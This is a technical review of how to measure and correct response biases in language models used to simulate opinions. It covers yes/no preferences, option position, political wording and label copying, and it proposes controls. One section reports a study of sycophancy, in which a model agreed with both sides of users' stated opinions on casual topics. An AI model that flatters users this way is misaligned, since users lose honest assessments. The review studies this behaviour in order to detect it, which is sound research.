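Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item personality test and compared the answers with those of 1,015,342 people. The models clearly tended to agree with the test's statements, often agreeing both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted.

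Their score for this "agree bias" is the average answer to the original items minus the average recoded answer to the reversed ones. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models, while the human average was close to zero. The score is twice the bias as Meyer and colleagues define it, so the biases were 0.3 and 0.75 points on a five-point scale. GPT-4's score was higher than 89% of people's, so it was not clearly outside the human range. The study tested only three models, all now obsolete, so it couldn't show whether leaning towards "agree" was typical. The larger study found leanings in both directions.

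Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, found no consistent direction in models' response biases. They tested nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families on 2,578 pairs of survey questions, 176 of which concerned acquiescence. No model matched the known human patterns on all five biases studied. Every model also changed its answers significantly in response to typos or scrambled letters, which barely affect people.

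The wording of the acquiescence questions may have contributed to the mixed results. One question originally asked whether the United States was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak. The new version began with "Wouldn't you agree", asked only whether the country was more united, and offered "yes" and "no" as answers. Braun objects that a "yes" to such a question can be ambiguous, and that negative wording affects people's answers too.

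More recent results support this objection. Hasan and colleagues compared two ways of wording negative questions. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "yes" to 10% of the questions that used "incorrect" or "invalid" and 66% of those that used "not correct" or "not valid". The wording of a negative question can therefore change an apparent preference for "no" into one for "yes".

### The evidence for a preference for "no"

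Braun avoided this ambiguity in most of his prompts. His study used 37,975 question variations based on legal texts. In the neutral version, he named both options, for example by asking whether a contract clause was valid or void. In other versions, he asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed. On the English tasks, replacing the named options with a plain yes-or-no question increased answers for the second option, now "no", by 31% to 203%.

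Braun concludes that the models are biased toward answering "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. His counts don't support this for the "disagree" question, because he compares them with the wrong option. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, which is the first option in the neutral version. GPT-4o chose that option 2,129 times and the second option 1,265 times. It answered "no" to the "disagree" question 1,476 times, 17% more often than it chose the second option but 31% less often than it chose the first.

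The formula for paired yes-or-no answers needs only the two "yes" rates, so it does not use the neutral version. The table applies it to the published English counts.

| Model | Chose the first option when both were named | "Yes" to "Do you agree...?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree...?" | Bias towards "yes", in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 67% | 59% | +13 |
| Mistral Small | 80% | 42% | 78% | +10 |
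| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 75% | 53% | +14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 38% | 92% | +15 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 57% | −1 |

By this measure, four of the models lean towards "yes", and GPT-4o has almost no leaning. Some of this could come from models overlooking the "dis" in "disagree" and so answering both questions alike. That could explain the results for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma, but not those for Mistral Small and Llama 3.3 70B, which answered "yes" to the "agree" question less than half the time.

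The models rejected the statement more often in both versions than expected from their neutral answers. They may lean towards disagreement, but the difference could also come from the neutral prompt, which always listed the option that later became "yes" first. If the models tended to pick the first option, their neutral answers would have overstated their support for it.

Other studies do find a lean towards "no". Huang and colleagues found one in moral judgments by comparing answers to questions worded with "wrong" and with "right", although "no" can be a reasonable answer to both. *RBCorr* (2026) also reports a moderate lean towards "No" across all its models on yes-or-no questions when the prompts included examples. A model may also lean towards a particular verdict rather than the word that expresses it, a distinction made in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026).

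Hasan and colleagues used logic questions with known right answers, which makes bias easier to separate from opinion. They subtracted each model's accuracy on questions where "no" was right from its accuracy on questions where "yes" was right. By this measure, 15 of the 29 models leaned towards "yes" and 14 towards "no". The differences ranged from +0.84 for the smallest Qwen3 model to −0.66 for the smallest Gemma 4 model.

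Even a score of this kind can depend on a few difficult questions. Claude Opus 4.7's score of −0.25, which looks like a preference for "no", came mainly from negated questions about invalid conclusions, where "yes" was right and the model's accuracy was only 25%. On questions without a negation, it was about equally accurate when the answer was "yes" (89%) and when it was "no" (87%). GPT-5.4-mini, by contrast, was less accurate when the answer was "yes" (67%) than when it was "no" (89%), even on questions without a negation.

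The studies don't point to one general bias. Some measure agreement with self-descriptions, which have no correct answer, and others measure accuracy on logic questions. Some compare a statement with its reversal, while others compare a yes-or-no question with a choice between two named options, so their results can also reflect a preference for the option listed first. To correct an opinion score, a researcher should estimate the bias with the same model, answer words and kind of statement as in the opinion test.

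### When a reversed question confirms a stance

Dong and colleagues asked 16 models whether using a tool was wise. "Yes" was the right answer to half the questions. They also reversed the question in three ways, asking whether using the tool would be unwise, whether the person should avoid it and whether it was a mistake. They found both stable judgments and a preference for "no".

Seven models stayed reluctant to use tools under all three reversals. Five of them (three Gemma models, phi-4 and Mistral Small) answered "yes" to only 19% to 36% of the questions asking whether the action was wise, but to 75% to 90% of those asking whether it was unwise or a mistake. These models were often wrong, since half of the tools would have helped, but their answers followed the meaning of the question.

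Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B tended to answer "no" to both framings. They said "yes" to 15% to 20% of the "wise" questions and, with one exception, to 9% to 26% of the reversed ones. Their bias, calculated with the formula for paired answers, was roughly −27 to −38 points. They looked cautious when asked whether a tool was wise, but reckless when asked whether it was a mistake. The remaining five models gave mixed results or showed no clear threshold for acting.

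Rewording the question without reversing it would not have exposed this. Dong and colleagues also tried five rewordings in which "yes" favoured the tool, such as asking whether it was "appropriate" or "the right tool". At least 15 of the 16 models still looked cautious under each one. A model can therefore answer many paraphrases the same way because it is biased toward a word, and only a reversal distinguishes that bias from an opinion.

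JEV served as a check on the method because it returns a probability and so has no answer word to prefer. Its estimated word preference was −0.20, with an uncertainty of 0.24, which is consistent with no preference. The four models that always favoured "no" scored between +3 and +4 on the same scale.

### Agreeing with both sides

When the statement is the user's own opinion, agreement may come from sycophancy. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested this by having the user take one side of a topic in one chat and the opposite side in another. Buchan prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, to act as a friend in a casual conversation and give its genuine opinion. The user then stated a view and asked whether the model agreed.

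The model agreed 90% of the time when the user said that books are better than movies and disagreed about as often when the user said the reverse, so it had a stable preference for books. Testing only the first framing would have made this preference look like sycophancy. On seven of the 25 topics, including cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee, the model agreed with both sides, with an average agreement of 93%. It almost never agreed with false claims about well-established facts, such as that the Earth is flat.

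A test of only one side would have led to the same conclusion about books as about cats. If a model agrees with one side 90% of the time and with the other 10%, the formula gives an opinion of 90% and a bias of zero. If it agrees with each side 93% of the time, the formula gives an opinion of 50% and a bias of +43 points.

When Buchan changed the prompt to ask only whether the model agreed with the statement, without mentioning a friend or a user, agreement on the seven topics fell from 93% to 5%. It fell to 2% when the prompt told the model to answer as an expert assessing a user's claim. In the formula's terms, the bias went from +43 to about −45 points for the same model and statements. Rejecting both sides is reasonable on a topic like cats and dogs, since neither has to be better. The expert prompt still attributed the opinion to a user, so the user's opinion alone did not cause the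 agreement. The casual, friendly setting seems to have mattered more.

Buchan also added a pattern of activity associated with disagreement to the model while it was writing its answers. This reduced agreement by 89% on the topics where the model had agreed with both sides, but by only 14% on true factual statements, although agreement had started at a similar level. One exception was the ethics of zoos, where the model had agreed with both sides but its agreement changed much less than expected. Agreement with both sides is therefore a useful warning sign that the model may have no view, but it doesn't prove this.

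A second small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, agreed with both the original and reversed framings on a similar set of topics. Larger models may behave differently, and the study repeated each question to the same model instead of testing many separate statements, so the contrast between topics is more informative than the exact percentages.

### Newer and larger models

Size alone doesn't remove response bias. Among the 46 open models that Meyer and colleagues studied, larger models had slightly less bias, but the correlations were weak (−0.14 to −0.25) and not statistically significant for any trait. Tjuatja and colleagues had also found no steady trend with size in the older Llama 2 models. But *RBCorr* reports that larger models, and those trained to follow instructions, usually spread their answers more evenly across the labels.

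The direction of the bias can also change within one model family. In the logic test by Hasan and colleagues, the Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters leaned strongly towards "yes", while the 4-billion model leaned strongly towards "no". The 8-billion model leaned towards "yes" again, and the two largest leaned towards "no". Researchers therefore can't use the bias measured in a small model to correct the results of a larger one from the same family.

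Newer models don't always have less response bias. In the tool test by Dong and colleagues, Qwen3-32B had a small preference for "no" (+0.41), while the newer Qwen3.5-27B had a large one (+3.24). Two versions of Mistral Small with the same number of parameters leaned in opposite directions on whether to use a tool. That difference could reflect their judgment as well as their choice of words.

Letting a model reason before it answers may reduce response bias. In the same study, reasoning made four Qwen models, three of them Qwen3.5 models, significantly less reluctant to say that a tool was wise. The published comparison uses only the original wording, so it doesn't show whether reasoning weakened the models' preference for answering "no" or changed their judgments about tools.

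The best evidence on stronger models comes from Meyer and colleagues, who tested ten proprietary models in April and May 2026. Across the instruments with reversed items, these models' average bias was 0.23, about half of the open models' 0.48. Their bias was about as large as the typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and roughly twice as large on openness and extraversion. Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 still gave noticeably different profiles on the original and reversed items. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, whose bias on opinion questions has not yet been measured in the same way.

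## Finding the confounds that balanced framings miss

A model can pass a balanced test because two of its biases cancel out. If it tends to affirm whatever a question proposes but also tends to avoid the word "yes", it may answer "yes" to a statement and its reversal about as often as an unbiased respondent would. The formula for paired answers then gives a bias of zero.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, by Haonan Huang of Princeton University, separates such preferences by varying several features of a question independently. Huang tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations with different reasoning settings. In 1.35 million calls, the models answered questions about 20 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted dying and sacrificing some people for the greater good. The prompts stated nobody's opinion, so the study doesn't measure label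 copying, but its method works for any test with yes-or-no answers.

### Word, position and verdict

Suppose a model replies "yes" to "Do you approve of this action? Answer only with yes or no." The reply affirms what the question proposes, uses the word "yes" and picks the first option. A preference for any one of these would produce the same reply.

Huang first asks each question in two directions ("Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?") and with the options in both orders ("yes or no" and "no or yes"). For each order:

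contrast = share of "yes" to "approve" + share of "yes" to "oppose" − 1

This is twice the bias in the earlier formula for yes-or-no answers. A preference for a word stays the same when the options change places, while a preference for a position changes sign. This gives:

word preference = (contrast with "yes" first + contrast with "no" first) / 2

position preference = (contrast with "yes" first − contrast with "no" first) / 2

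The word preference still includes any preference for affirming, because "yes" always affirms. Huang therefore replaces the words with letters, as in "'A' for yes or 'B' for no", and reverses the letters' meanings in half of the prompts. Two directions, two letter meanings and two orders make eight prompts. The table leaves out the order and shows how three simple respondents would answer the remaining four prompts.

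| Question | Meaning of the letters | Approves of the action | Always picks A | Always affirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | A = yes, B = no | A | A | A |
| Do you approve? | A = no, B = yes | B | A | B |
| Do you oppose? | A = yes, B = no | B | A | A |
| Do you oppose? | A = no, B = yes | A | A | B |

The respondent who approves and the one who always picks A both affirm in two of the four prompts. Only the last respondent affirms in all four. The share of affirmative answers across the four prompts therefore measures a preference for the affirmative verdict, whatever the respondent's opinion or favourite letter. On Huang's scale, 50% counts as 0 and 100% as +1.

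### Opposite results for two models

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest contrast in the study, −0.91 with "yes" first. Its word preference accounts for −0.70 of this and its position preference for −0.21. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a contrast of −0.08, which is compatible with no bias. The table converts the published figures into shares of affirmative answers, averaged over the two directions. An unbiased respondent would score 50% in every row.

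| Answer format | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes or no" | 5% | 46% |
| "No or yes" | 26% | 51% |
| Letters | 52% | 71% |

Sonnet 4.5's preference for the negative verdict disappeared when it answered with letters. This is evidence against the charitable reading that it was neutral and so neither approved nor opposed, because a neutral respondent would have rejected both questions with letters too. The evidence is incomplete, however, because the letter result rests on 11 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis. Many of the model's other replies did not contain a readable choice of letter. The model also clearly preferred B over A (0.40 on the same scale), so the letters introduced their own bias.

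Luna's verdict preference was +0.42, the largest in the study. With letters as labels, it said it approved of the proposed action about 57% of the time and opposed it about 85% of the time. Neutrality can't explain why these rates add up to more than 100%, since a neutral respondent would tend to deny both. The preference also appeared with digits, plus and minus signs, and two other pairs of labels, at all three reasoning settings Huang tested.

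A test that only balanced yes-or-no questions would rate Sonnet 4.5 as one of the worst models and Luna as one of the best. Huang concludes that such tests give good ratings to the models whose largest bias they can't detect. Luna's yes-or-no answers are still usable if its preferences cancel in that format, because they then don't distort an opinion score from paired yes-or-no answers. The problem arises when a researcher measures bias with "yes" and "no" and then uses the result to correct a test whose answers are letters or numbers.

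It is also unclear whether Luna always has a bias toward affirming, which is offset in the yes-or-no prompts by a bias against the word "yes", or whether the letters create the bias toward affirming. The yes-or-no prompts can't distinguish these explanations, because "yes" is always the affirming answer.

More reasoning changed Luna's biases, but the contrast did not show it. Across the three reasoning settings, the verdict preference fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then to +0.22, while the contrast stayed between −0.07 and −0.09.

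### How much depends on the question

The size of Luna's verdict preference depends on how the question is reversed. In another experiment, Huang rewrote the whole question to ask about the opposite course of action, instead of changing "approve" to "oppose". Luna's verdict preference fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with an uncertainty interval that included zero. A preference for the word "no" appeared instead (−0.29, compared with −0.03 before). Sonnet 4.5's contrast barely changed, from −0.91 to −0.96. The +0.42 is therefore good evidence about how Luna answers one kind of question, but it only weakly supports a general preference for affirming.

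The choice of dilemmas affects the measured bias too. Huang also had the models rate how acceptable each course of action was, and found that biases appeared mainly on dilemmas where a model rated the two courses about equally. When a model has a firm opinion, a preference about words is unlikely to change its answer. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no word preference, so its low score is informative. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, so its low score may just reflect its firm views. An opinion test should likewise include some queries on which the model has no strong leaning before it sees the stated opinion.

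### Political cues in a reversed statement

A researcher might reverse "States with strict gun control laws have fewer gun deaths" by writing "States that protect gun rights have fewer gun deaths". Most people who accept one would reject the other, so the two statements get opposite labels. But gun owners use the phrase "gun rights", and a model may react to the phrase as well as to the claim.

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, measured such reactions in ten models, using ten political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. In one experiment, they changed only the loaded terms. One version of a statement said that Britain should give military assistance "to the Ukrainian government in response to Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the other used "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation" instead. In another, they wrote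 separate statements with opposing premises. One said that immigrants contribute more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and another said that immigration lowers wages and takes jobs from American workers.

On multiple-choice questions, the loaded premises shifted the models' average scores by 0.34 to 1.26 points on a five-point scale. This does not show that a premise changed anyone's simulated view by 1.26 points. The researchers reversed the scores for one side's statements, so a model that agrees with both sides produces a gap even if the premises have no effect on it. The seven open models gave the two sides' statements average agreement scores of 4.29 and 2.47, which gives:

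premise gap = 4.29 − (6 − 2.47) = 0.76

Applying the earlier formula for paired answers to the same two averages gives a response bias of 0.38. This bias is always half the gap, so the gap alone can't show whether a model is responding to a political cue or just tends to agree. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that combinations of topic and country where a model, on average, agreed with both sides accounted for 38% of the gap in the open models and 16% in the three closed ones. Agreeing with both sides can also be reasonable, since immigrants could pay more in taxes than they receive and still lower some workers' wages.

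The loaded terms provide cleaner evidence because both versions propose the same policy, so a constant tendency to agree cancels out when their scores are subtracted. Changing only the terms shifted scores by 0.16 to 1.55 points. In the open models, it moved 24% of the multiple-choice answers from one side of the issue to the other. The rate was 21% for GPT-6 Luna, a newer model than GPT-5.6-Luna, but below 1% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

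Using terms from both sides does not necessarily cancel the cues. Compared with questions from national election surveys, wording that favoured one side shifted the models by 0.74 points and wording that favoured the other shifted them by 0.23 points in the opposite direction. The average of the two would be about 0.26 points away from the survey questions. (Some of this could come from differences between the questions, since these averages include the separately written premises.)

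Even the choice of neutral question affects the result. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on questions about 20 everyday decisions, such as whether to drink coffee or tea. Adding "right?" to a claim that one option was better lowered agreement by an average of 7 points compared with the question "Is coffee the better choice?" The drop was 1 point when the prompt named both options, and 17 points when the neutral question was "Should I go with coffee?" The models agreed with these neutral questions 48%, 31% and 71% of the time, respectively, which left different amounts of room for a drop.

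A good control for political cues is to write each framing in two vocabularies while keeping its direction and label the same. For the gun example, the researcher could write "strict gun laws" and "strict gun control laws" in otherwise identical sentences. If the model's answer changes, the vocabulary caused the change. This control fails when no neutral term exists, or when the two terms describe different things. For example, "special military operation" and "unprovoked invasion" each signal a side, but they also make different claims about who started the war.

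Cues are harder to interpret in a stated opinion than in a query. A person who talks about "illegal immigrants" may well hold different views from one who talks about "undocumented migrants", so a model that responds to the term is using real information about people. But if the researcher introduced the term when writing the reversal, the model is using false information, because the person never used that term.

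### Neutral labels

Replacing "yes" and "no" with letters shows how much of an effect comes from the answer words. Parikh asked about both options of every decision, which removes a constant preference for "yes", but not one that grows when the user adds "right?". So he repeated the test on 102 models with the answers A and B, where each letter meant "yes" in one version and "no" in the other.

Of the 49 models that had clearly agreed less after "right?", 48 still did so when answering with letters. But much of the extra agreement in the other models disappeared. Phi-4's effect fell from +24 points to +6, and Qwen-2.5-72B's from +16 to zero. The models that resisted the user's suggestion were therefore responding to how the user asked, while some that seemed to give in were mostly saying "yes" more often.

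In a test with a stated opinion, letter answers could also distinguish two kinds of copying. Suppose the prompt says it is "probably false" that ghosts are not real, and the query offers "A" for "probably true" and "B" for "probably false". A model that tends to repeat the words "probably false" has less opportunity to do so, while one that has learned to reject whatever statement comes next in such a prompt will still pick B. If copying falls sharply with letter answers, the model was probably repeating words. No study covered here has tried this.

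Letter answers have three weaknesses. Models can be biased toward one letter, as Sonnet 4.5 was, so the researcher has to test both assignments of letters to answers. The model also has to keep track of what each letter means, which may introduce errors. Finally, a forced choice hides the reason for an answer. In Parikh's study, a coder read 47 longer replies that began with "no" and found that 24 were refusals or amounted to "it depends". A low rate of agreement can therefore mean that the model disagrees or that it is avoiding a choice.

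### Calibration against an empty query

Calibration measures a model's bias toward each label when there is nothing to judge, then corrects its answers for that bias. The researcher replaces the query with something free of content, such as "N/A", and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. Suppose the model then gives "true" a probability of 70% and "false" 30%, and on a real query gives them 60% and 40%. Dividing each real-query probability by its content-free counterpart gives 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.86 for "true" and 0.40 / 0.30 = 1.33 for "false", so the corrected answer is "false".

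In an opinion test, the same method could estimate how strongly a stated label shifts the model's answer toward that label, regardless of the query. The researcher would compare the model's answer probabilities for an empty query after "probably true" and after "probably false". If they differ a lot, the label influences the model even when there is no second opinion to infer.

The method has a mixed record as a correction. Reif and Schwartz tried it on open models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, all now several generations old. Calibrating with "N/A" and similar strings improved accuracy little or not at all, and it made label bias considerably worse in models trained to follow instructions. Calibrating with random words from the task's subject worked better, but it mostly failed to help the instruction-trained models once the prompt contained eight or more examples. Reif and Schwartz suspect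 that meaningless inputs are too unlike anything the models saw in training.

They proposed leave-one-out calibration, which uses the examples already in the prompt. It removes one example, so that the model can't copy the answer from the prompt, and then asks the model about it. It repeats this for each example. With eight or sixteen examples, this improved accuracy and reduced bias more than the other two kinds of calibration, though considerable bias remained.

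Calibration has further limits in opinion tests. It requires probabilities, which not every model provider returns. Leave-one-out calibration needs several stated opinions, so it can't help with a prompt that contains only one. Calibration with an empty query will miss a wording matcher, which copies the label of the most similar sentence, because an empty query resembles none of the stated opinions. Like balancing, calibration can also remove the effect of a person's real habit of agreeing when it removes majority-label bias.

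### Logical-consistency checks

Some mistakes can be found without any human answers, because simulated opinions can contradict each other. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, had models rate how harmful various claims were to particular groups, answering as a man, as a woman and as an average person. If men give a claim an average rating of 2 and women 4, the average for both together has to lie between 2 and 4, whatever the mix of men and women, so a simulated average of 5 would contradict the other two ratings.

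The researchers required this to hold for a minimum share of the claims on a topic. Only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt passed when the minimum was 80%, and 2 passed when it was 90%. In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether one fixed mix of men and women could explain all the averages on a topic, and 19 combinations passed. GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model in the study, did not do much better than the others.

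These low rates probably exaggerate the incoherence. When a model's simulated men and women give nearly the same ratings, the overall average must fall in the narrow gap between them to count as coherent, and random variation can easily push it outside. On abortion claims, GPT-5-mini's men and women differed by only 0.10 points on average. A fairer test would allow a small margin around the two group averages, or use only claims on which the groups clearly differ.

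The same idea applies to individual opinions. If a simulated person finds it certainly true that some people can talk to the dead, that person can't also find it probably true that no one can. A simulated person also shouldn't be more confident that ghosts exist and can speak than that ghosts exist. These checks are easy to run because they need no survey data, and they can reveal that a model is copying labels or misreading negations.

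Passing tests with balanced framings is weak evidence that a model is accurate. A model that gave every simulated person the same coherent beliefs would never contradict itself, but it couldn't be used to tell people apart.

### Shuffling stated opinions among respondents

Another control replaces each simulated respondent's stated opinion with somebody else's and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. The researcher still compares the model's answer with the respondent's own. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they swapped demographic profiles but kept each person's earlier answers.

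Shuffling keeps the overall label distribution but breaks the link between a person's stated opinion and their answer to the query. If accuracy doesn't fall, the stated opinion wasn't helping the model. The model may have relied on demographics, or given everyone the most common answer.

A fall in accuracy does not rule out copying. In the earlier example of two evenly divided opinions with a correlation of 0.3, a model that copies the label is right 65% of the time. After shuffling, the label belongs to a random person, so its accuracy falls to 50%. A model that understands both statements and predicts that the two opinions match would show the same fall.

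The control can detect copying if the researcher keeps each person's label but attaches it to an unrelated statement, so that "probably true that some people can talk to the dead" becomes "probably true that regular exercise improves sleep". A model that copies the label still scores 65%, because the label is as informative as before. A model that relies on the meaning falls to 50%, because the new statement contains no useful information. This version is suitable only as a check, not as a simulation, because the prompt now attributes an invented opinion to the person.

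The researcher can also shuffle the stated opinions only among people in the same political party. If accuracy stays the same, the model may have used the stated opinion only as a sign of the person's party. In the earlier example of two groups with agreement rates of 90% and 40%, copying was right for 67% of people. Shuffling the opinions across the whole sample lowers this to 54.5%, but shuffling them within each group leaves it at 67%, because the answers were linked only through group membership. Shuffling within parties also avoids creating implausible people, such as a committed Democrat with strongly Republican opinions.

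Ordinary shuffling does not always require new model calls. If the prompt contains a stated opinion but no demographics, the researcher can score each existing model answer against a different respondent's answer, which gives the same result as running the shuffled prompts. If the prompt also contains demographics, the researcher has to make new calls, because shuffling creates combinations of opinion and demographics that the model has not been run on.

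### Free-text answers coded by a separate model

The researcher can also drop the answer options and let the model reply in its own words, then have another model classify the reply. This removes any preference for an answer word, letter or printed position. It also allows undecided replies.

Huang used this method on 23,035 replies to the moral dilemmas, with two judge models from different companies. Both judges found a clear decision in 97.5% of the replies. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both classified, and disagreed only about whether a reply contained a decision, not about which side it took. The coded decisions also correlated with the models' ratings of the two courses of action, with a median correlation of 0.87. The earlier yes-or-no biases therefore did not mean that the models lacked stable judgments.

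Political opinions, such as a short, carefully balanced comment on immigration, are harder to code than answers to a moral dilemma with two possible actions. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked for answers of up to 50 words, which three judge models placed on a five-point scale. Any two judges chose the same broad category (for, against or neutral) for 70% to 78% of the open models' answers, but for only 40% to 58% of the closed models' answers. The share of the open models' answers that changed sides when the loaded terms changed also depended heavily on the judge, ranging from 7.8% with one to 20.5% with another.

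Asking for free-text answers doesn't remove cues in the question. The loaded premises had a larger effect in open answers than in multiple-choice ones for eight of the ten models, reaching 2.21 points for Mistral Large. This is partly because the open questions took the premise for granted, so a model that simply answered them would seem to share it. One question was "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?"

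Asking for a free-text answer doesn't prevent label copying if the stated opinion keeps its label, because a model can write "This person would say that is probably false" as easily as it can select the option. To remove the label, the researcher could state the opinion in plain words ("You don't believe that anyone can talk to the dead") and code a free-text answer to the query. This loses the difference between "probably" and "certainly", and a model could still imitate the negative form of the sentence. But it is a useful comparison for a small part of the sample because there is no answer label to repeat.

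### Choosing the cheapest control

Few tests need every control. For example, Huang's eight letter prompts make sense when a yes-or-no test has passed but the researcher plans to change the answer format. Human coding is worth the effort only if free-text answers affect the conclusion. For each suspected confound, the table gives the control that takes the least work and the result that would reveal the confound.

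| Suspected confound | Cheapest control | Result that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the only label in the prompt | Reverse the stated opinion and keep the query | The answer changes sides |
| Copying from the most similar sentence | With both framings in the prompt, ask a query worded like the one with the opposite keying | The answer repeats that framing's label |
| Following the last label | Change the order of the two framings | The answer changes with the order |
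| Pull towards the prompt's labels, whatever the query | Replace the query with "N/A", if the model returns probabilities | The probabilities change with the stated label |
| Misreading "not" | Ask about invented facts, with no stated opinion | Errors increase in the negated versions |
| Preference for "yes" or "true" | Ask the query and its reversal, with no stated opinion | Both get the same label |
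| Preference for a printed position | Change the order of the answer options | The answer follows the position |
| Preference for the affirmative verdict | Use letters with both meanings, and ask in both directions | The model affirms much more than half of the time |
| Political cue in the wording | Replace only the loaded term | The answer changes |
| Ignoring the stated opinion | Score the answers against other respondents' answers, or rerun with shuffled opinions if the prompt has demographics | Accuracy barely falls |
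| Using the opinion only as a sign of party | Shuffle the stated opinions within each party | Accuracy barely falls |
| Incoherent simulated groups | Compare the simulated average with the group averages | The average lies clearly outside their range |
| A forced choice that hides "it depends" | Ask for free-text answers and read a small sample | Many answers take neither side |
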